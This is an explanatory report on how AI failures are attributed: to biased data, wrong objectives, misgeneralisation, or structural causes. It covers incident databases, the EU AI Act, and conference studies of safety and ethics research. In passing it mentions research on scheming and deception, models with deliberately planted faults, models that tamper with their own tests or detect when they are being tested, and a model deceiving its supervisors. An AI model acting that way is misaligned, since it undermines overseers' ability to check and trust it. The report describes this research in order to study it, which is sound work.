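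Researchers who warn about wrong objectives are often vague about what the right objective would be. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object that current alignment methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. They read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied on preferences instead. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language systems behave in socially desirable ways. When annotators labelled the behaviour each paper was aiming for, the most frequent label was "underspecified". The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some papers may have been clearer in the full text.

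If a model can get good training scores with the wrong rule, researchers need evidence other than scores. Interpretability researchers look for it inside the network, as OpenAI did when it found the "toxic persona" feature. Other researchers test for hidden goals by creating situations where two goals would lead to different behaviour. They also build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted fault. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether a detection method finds it.

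*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) roughly measures how much work each remedy has attracted. It assigns a main topic to papers on AI safety and AI ethics at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. The middle column below approximately matches these topics to the explanations and is not from the study.

| Main topic | Closest explanation | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Biased data | 1,778 |
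| Audits and audit methods | Biased data or structural causes | 178 |
| Documentation and transparency | Biased data | 93 |
| Alignment training | Wrong objective | 398 |
| Supervising systems whose work is hard to judge | Wrong objective | 113 |
| Interpretability | Misgeneralisation | 761 |
| Scheming and deception | Misgeneralisation | 14 |
| Model organisms | Misgeneralisation | 3 |

The match is loose because many fairness papers change the loss rather than the data, and interpretability has uses besides finding wrong goals. The last two rows also understate the work on hidden goals, because Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, and companies such as Anthropic often publish their studies of misbehaving models themselves.

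### How incident databases assign causes

The AI Incident Database uses several classification schemes that divide causes differently. An early one, *CSETv0*, covers about 100 incidents. Annotators chose "specification" for 45 of them, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. They chose "robustness" for 35, in which the surroundings or inputs made the system unsafe, and "assurance" for 16, in which people could not adequately monitor or control it. The cause was unclear in 22 cases.

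This scheme has no category for bad data, so an annotator would probably have to put a biased hiring tool under "specification", because its designers did not intend the bias. Like "wrong objective" when used loosely, that category is too broad, since almost every failure departs from what somebody intended.

In *GMF*, a later and more detailed scheme, annotators mark a cause as "known" if it almost certainly contributed and "potential" if it probably did. The most common known causes are a failure to generalise (68 incidents) and unsafe exposure or access (47). The most common potential cause is a limited dataset (26), which is not among the five most common known causes.

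Data may be suspected as the cause of a failure more often than it is confirmed, because news reports rarely describe what a company trained its model on. A failure to generalise is easier to assert, since anyone can see that a system coped with familiar cases and then failed on a new one. But that claim often restates what happened without explaining why the model learned the rule it did.

The cause assigned to an incident can depend on the classification scheme, as the CoastRunners boat shows. The database lists the case as *Incident 65* and names OpenAI as the alleged developer, deployer and harmed party. CSETv0 classes it as a specification problem, which puts the fault with the people who chose the reward. An automatic classifier using a scheme from MIT named the AI as the main cause and labelled the incident as an AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although the boat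 had pursued the goal its developers gave it.

The MIT scheme also separates two kinds of harm. By early 2025, the database's *MIT* page listed 270 incidents under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and 200 under "Discrimination and Toxicity". A face-analysis service that fails on darker-skinned women belongs in both. Counting only the first category to measure how often AI systems malfunction could miss many of the best-documented cases.

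The most common kind of incident involving generative AI arises partly from how people use it, which none of the technical explanations covers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from two public databases by hand. How someone used the system contributed to 301, including 198 cases of malicious use, many involving deepfakes. Hallucination contributed to 56 and poor training data to 25. A model that produces a convincing fake video for a fraudster has done what the user asked, so neither cleaner data nor a more faithful model would help.

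Some incidents happened only because two things went wrong. When lawyers gave courts false information from a chatbot, the chatbot had made it up and the lawyers had failed to check it. Either a more accurate chatbot or a more careful lawyer would have prevented the harm, so both causes pass the single-change test.

These figures describe what people report, and the researchers warn that they probably don't reflect how common each cause is. Deepfakes attract news coverage, whereas companies have little reason to publicise faults they find in their own data or safeguards. The databases are even less informative about institutions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents and found only 48 with a report tagged as a response from the developer, the deployer or someone else in society. For the rest, there is little evidence to show whether a change in the institution would have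 prevented a recurrence.

### Data quality and systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains rules, written at different times, that reflect different explanations of failure. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, with duties that depended on a system's risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The Act became law in 2024.

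The data explanation influenced law most clearly in Article 10 of the EU AI Act. The article covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases.

Article 10 also covers some faults better described as wrong objectives, because developers have to examine their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. Under such a rule, the developers of the American health-cost algorithm would have had to justify using cost as a measure of medical need, which might have exposed the real problem.

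The rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" are much less specific about the cause of a failure. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whether a dangerous behaviour came from the text, the reward or the way the model generalised. They suit the objective and generalisation explanations better than a data check would, because a model with a wrong goal may have learned it from data that would pass inspection.

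The newer rules, which cover general-purpose models, came into force first. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They moved the deadline for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for others to August 2028, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. This delayed the data duties in Article 10 but did not change their content. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. As of December 2026, the office can therefore act against the developer of a very large model, while most developers of hiring software have another year before Article 10 applies to them.

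That order does not show that lawmakers had stopped seeing biased data as a cause of AI failure. The official reasons for the amendments were simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time.

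A small part of the Act also reflects the structural explanation. Mills notes that a company takes on the developer's duties if it sells someone else's system under its own name, modifies it substantially or adapts it for a high-risk use. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can't simply blame the company that trained it.

Silva and Oduro cite laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 as signs that politics has shifted towards preventing catastrophes. New York's law requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks. Those laws and the EU's later chapter deal with the developers of powerful general models, a group that hardly existed when the first bias audits appeared.

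### Two studies of AI conferences

Two studies have tried to measure how research on AI's harms divides between "safety" and "ethics", categories that only roughly match the explanations in this report. Silva and Oduro count the health-cost study among the work that AI ethics grew out of, although its main lesson was about a wrong objective. Work on medical models that fail at a new hospital concerns generalisation, but it would fall into neither group under some classifications.

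Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442. They counted 2,874 papers as pure safety because all their keywords came from the safety list, 2,959 as pure ethics by the same rule, and 609 as mixed.

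They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking people who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field, either safety or ethics. That is far more than the roughly half expected if people in two groups of similar size were paired at random.

The same study reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were to other safety researchers and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were to other ethics researchers. Both figures are below the overall one because each link between the groups counts against both groups' shares but only once in the overall share. For example, if there were 100 links within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them, safety's share would be 100 out of 136 and ethics' share 77 out of 113. Overall, 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, would be within a group.

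This arithmetic works only if links involving authors who do both kinds of work are not counted separately. Such authors made up 51% of the network, and they were apparently either left out of the calculation or assigned to the side they leaned towards. The finding that collaborations between the two sides are rare is therefore compatible with half of the regular authors doing both kinds of work.

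Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in any research network have very many co-authors. The distance between people is better evidence of separation. Within five steps, a path connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

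Silva and Oduro studied the content of papers instead. They gave the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers to a language model, which picked out possible safety and ethics papers. A second pass kept those in which safety or ethics was at least as important as any other aim, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety, share of all papers (%) | 0.5 | 6.4 |
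| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics, share of all papers (%) | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

The definitions produce part of this contrast. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on the harm AI does to people and groups, so we would expect most ethics papers to mention harm. They also told the model not to count a mention of catastrophic risk as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could count as mentioning no harm. Finally, they classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics, and they acknowledge that the lack of race in safety research is partly a result of this choice.

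They therefore added a measure that did not depend on the categories. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others had found that safety measures themselves caused harm, such as toxic-language filters that worked against speakers of African American English. The researchers described this as an ethics problem, although a filter that suppresses harmless speech is also a safety measure that doesn't work.

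How much safety research there seems to be also depends on how safety is defined. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's earlier study had called safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as safety and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that the earlier one had called ethics. Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness as safety, whereas Silva and Oduro limit the term mostly to highly capable systems. The narrower definition suits a study of recent worries about such systems, but it leaves out much of the research on shortcuts and changed conditions.

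Both studies used language models to sort papers, which adds some error. When Silva and Oduro repeated their work with a different model, the two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper in the first pass, 85% of those in the second, and 85% of decisions about whether an abstract mentioned social harm. One of the researchers then checked 131 disagreements by hand and agreed with the original model in 96 of them. The choice of what to count as harm matters more than these errors, which could change the 11% somewhat but could not close a gap of 67 points.

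### The dispute between safety and ethics researchers

Each community has a long-standing complaint about the other, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument and the scoping argument. In the distraction argument, ethics researchers say that a focus on unlikely, distant catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that people already suffer. In the scoping argument, safety researchers and engineers say that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are too hard to turn into changes to a model.

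The usual reply to the first complaint is that extinction would be worse than anything else. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but deciding how to spend the next research grant also requires knowing how likely extinction is and how much the grant would reduce that likelihood.

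The publication figures, however, don't suggest that safety research grew at the expense of ethics research. Ethics research kept a share of between about 5% and 7% of papers as safety research grew, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled because the conferences themselves were expanding. The figures can't show how much ethics research there would have been without the interest in safety. Most safety papers didn't deal with distant catastrophes. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk was the main topic of only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers.

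The complaint is stronger when applied to company policy. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous model abilities would require them to act. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control but include no threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Most frameworks therefore commit a developer to act if a model could help build a weapon, but not if it systematically disadvantages Black job applicants. Existing law may already forbid such discrimination, which is a reason to leave it out of the frameworks, but only where someone enforces that law.

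Silva and Oduro also argue that safety researchers overlook anti-Black racism because of the AI safety movement's intellectual roots, which they connect to eugenics. They can't test this with their counts, because specialisation would also produce a gap between the fields. Researchers who want to publish on racial bias already have conferences devoted to it. But specialisation would not excuse the gap where safety filters cause the harm.

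The second complaint, that the recommendations are vague, is partly fair. When Gebru told LeCun during the PULSE dispute that harm could not be reduced to biased datasets, an engineer might reasonably have asked what to change instead. But much ethics research is already technical. More than two thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's study used automated metrics. Audits also led face-analysis companies to release better products within months.

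The same complaint applies to alignment research. "Human values" is no more precise than "justice", and Smart and colleagues found that most of the alignment papers they read left the term undefined. Engineers made progress by replacing it with something they could measure, which of two answers people prefer. Ethics researchers do the same when they replace "fairness" with equal error rates. A system can do well on either measure without doing what people wanted.

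Some structural recommendations, such as not using risk scores to decide who goes to jail before trial, will never be built into a model. A legislature or a court can carry them out, so it is a mistake to treat them as failed engineering proposals.

The two communities' remedies could conflict even if both were fully funded. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) use hallucination as an example in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. A researcher worried about misinformation will want chatbots to make fewer things up. A researcher worried about AI systems taking control may object unless other safeguards accompany the change, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world is better at deceiving its supervisors.

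This example is somewhat strained, since few people would defend hallucination as a safety measure, and a model that reports its uncertainty honestly is easier to supervise. Even so, researchers who agree that a model should be "aligned" may disagree about whether a given change improves it.

### Ideas, money and chatbots

The timing of the growth in safety research fits the spread of chatbots much better than the appearance of new explanations. "Concrete Problems" came out in 2016 and the account of inner alignment in 2019, but Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers in 2020. They found 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Conference papers typically take many months to write and review, so the jump in 2024 is consistent with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

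The topics of safety papers changed in the same direction. Between 2020 and 2025, the share about interpreting or understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, while the share about attacking, testing and restraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Once millions of people could type anything into a chatbot, developers had a practical reason to find out what would make it misbehave.

Shares can mislead here because the starting numbers were so small. Research on the abstract theory of agents grew from six papers to about eight, even though its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Interpretability grew from 19 papers to more than 400, and its share also fell. Both shares fell because newer topics grew faster.

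New capabilities also gave researchers new behaviour to explain. Nobody could study a model that tampers with its own tests until models could write programs. The case for looking inside models is stronger now that some can detect when they are being tested, but researchers had already made it in writing before any model could do so.

Funding is the hardest rival cause to assess. Smart and colleagues mention the UK AI Security Institute's £15 million Alignment Project, but it dates from 2025, so it can't have caused the previous year's jump in papers, although it may support later growth. We also can't tell from one programme whether funders moved money away from fairness. Testing that would require yearly funding totals for both fields, including what companies spend on their own staff, and evidence of whether the money came before or after the papers.

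Learning from human feedback probably owes much of its success to its commercial value. It began partly as an answer to badly specified rewards, but it also made language models follow instructions, which made them easier to sell. A company would have had good reason to adopt it even without having heard of specification gaming. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". Interpretability and datasheets contribute less obviously to sales, and companies have had to find other reasons to pay for them.

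The explanations seem to have affected how researchers work more than how many of them there are. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 38% of safety papers examined the inside of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers. About 10% of ethics papers drew on evidence from human participants and 5% on deployed systems, compared with about 1% of safety papers for each. This is partly because the definitions assign most interpretability work to safety. But each group also chooses evidence according to where it expects to find the fault, which could be a hidden goal in the network or a problem that shows up in a hospital's records.
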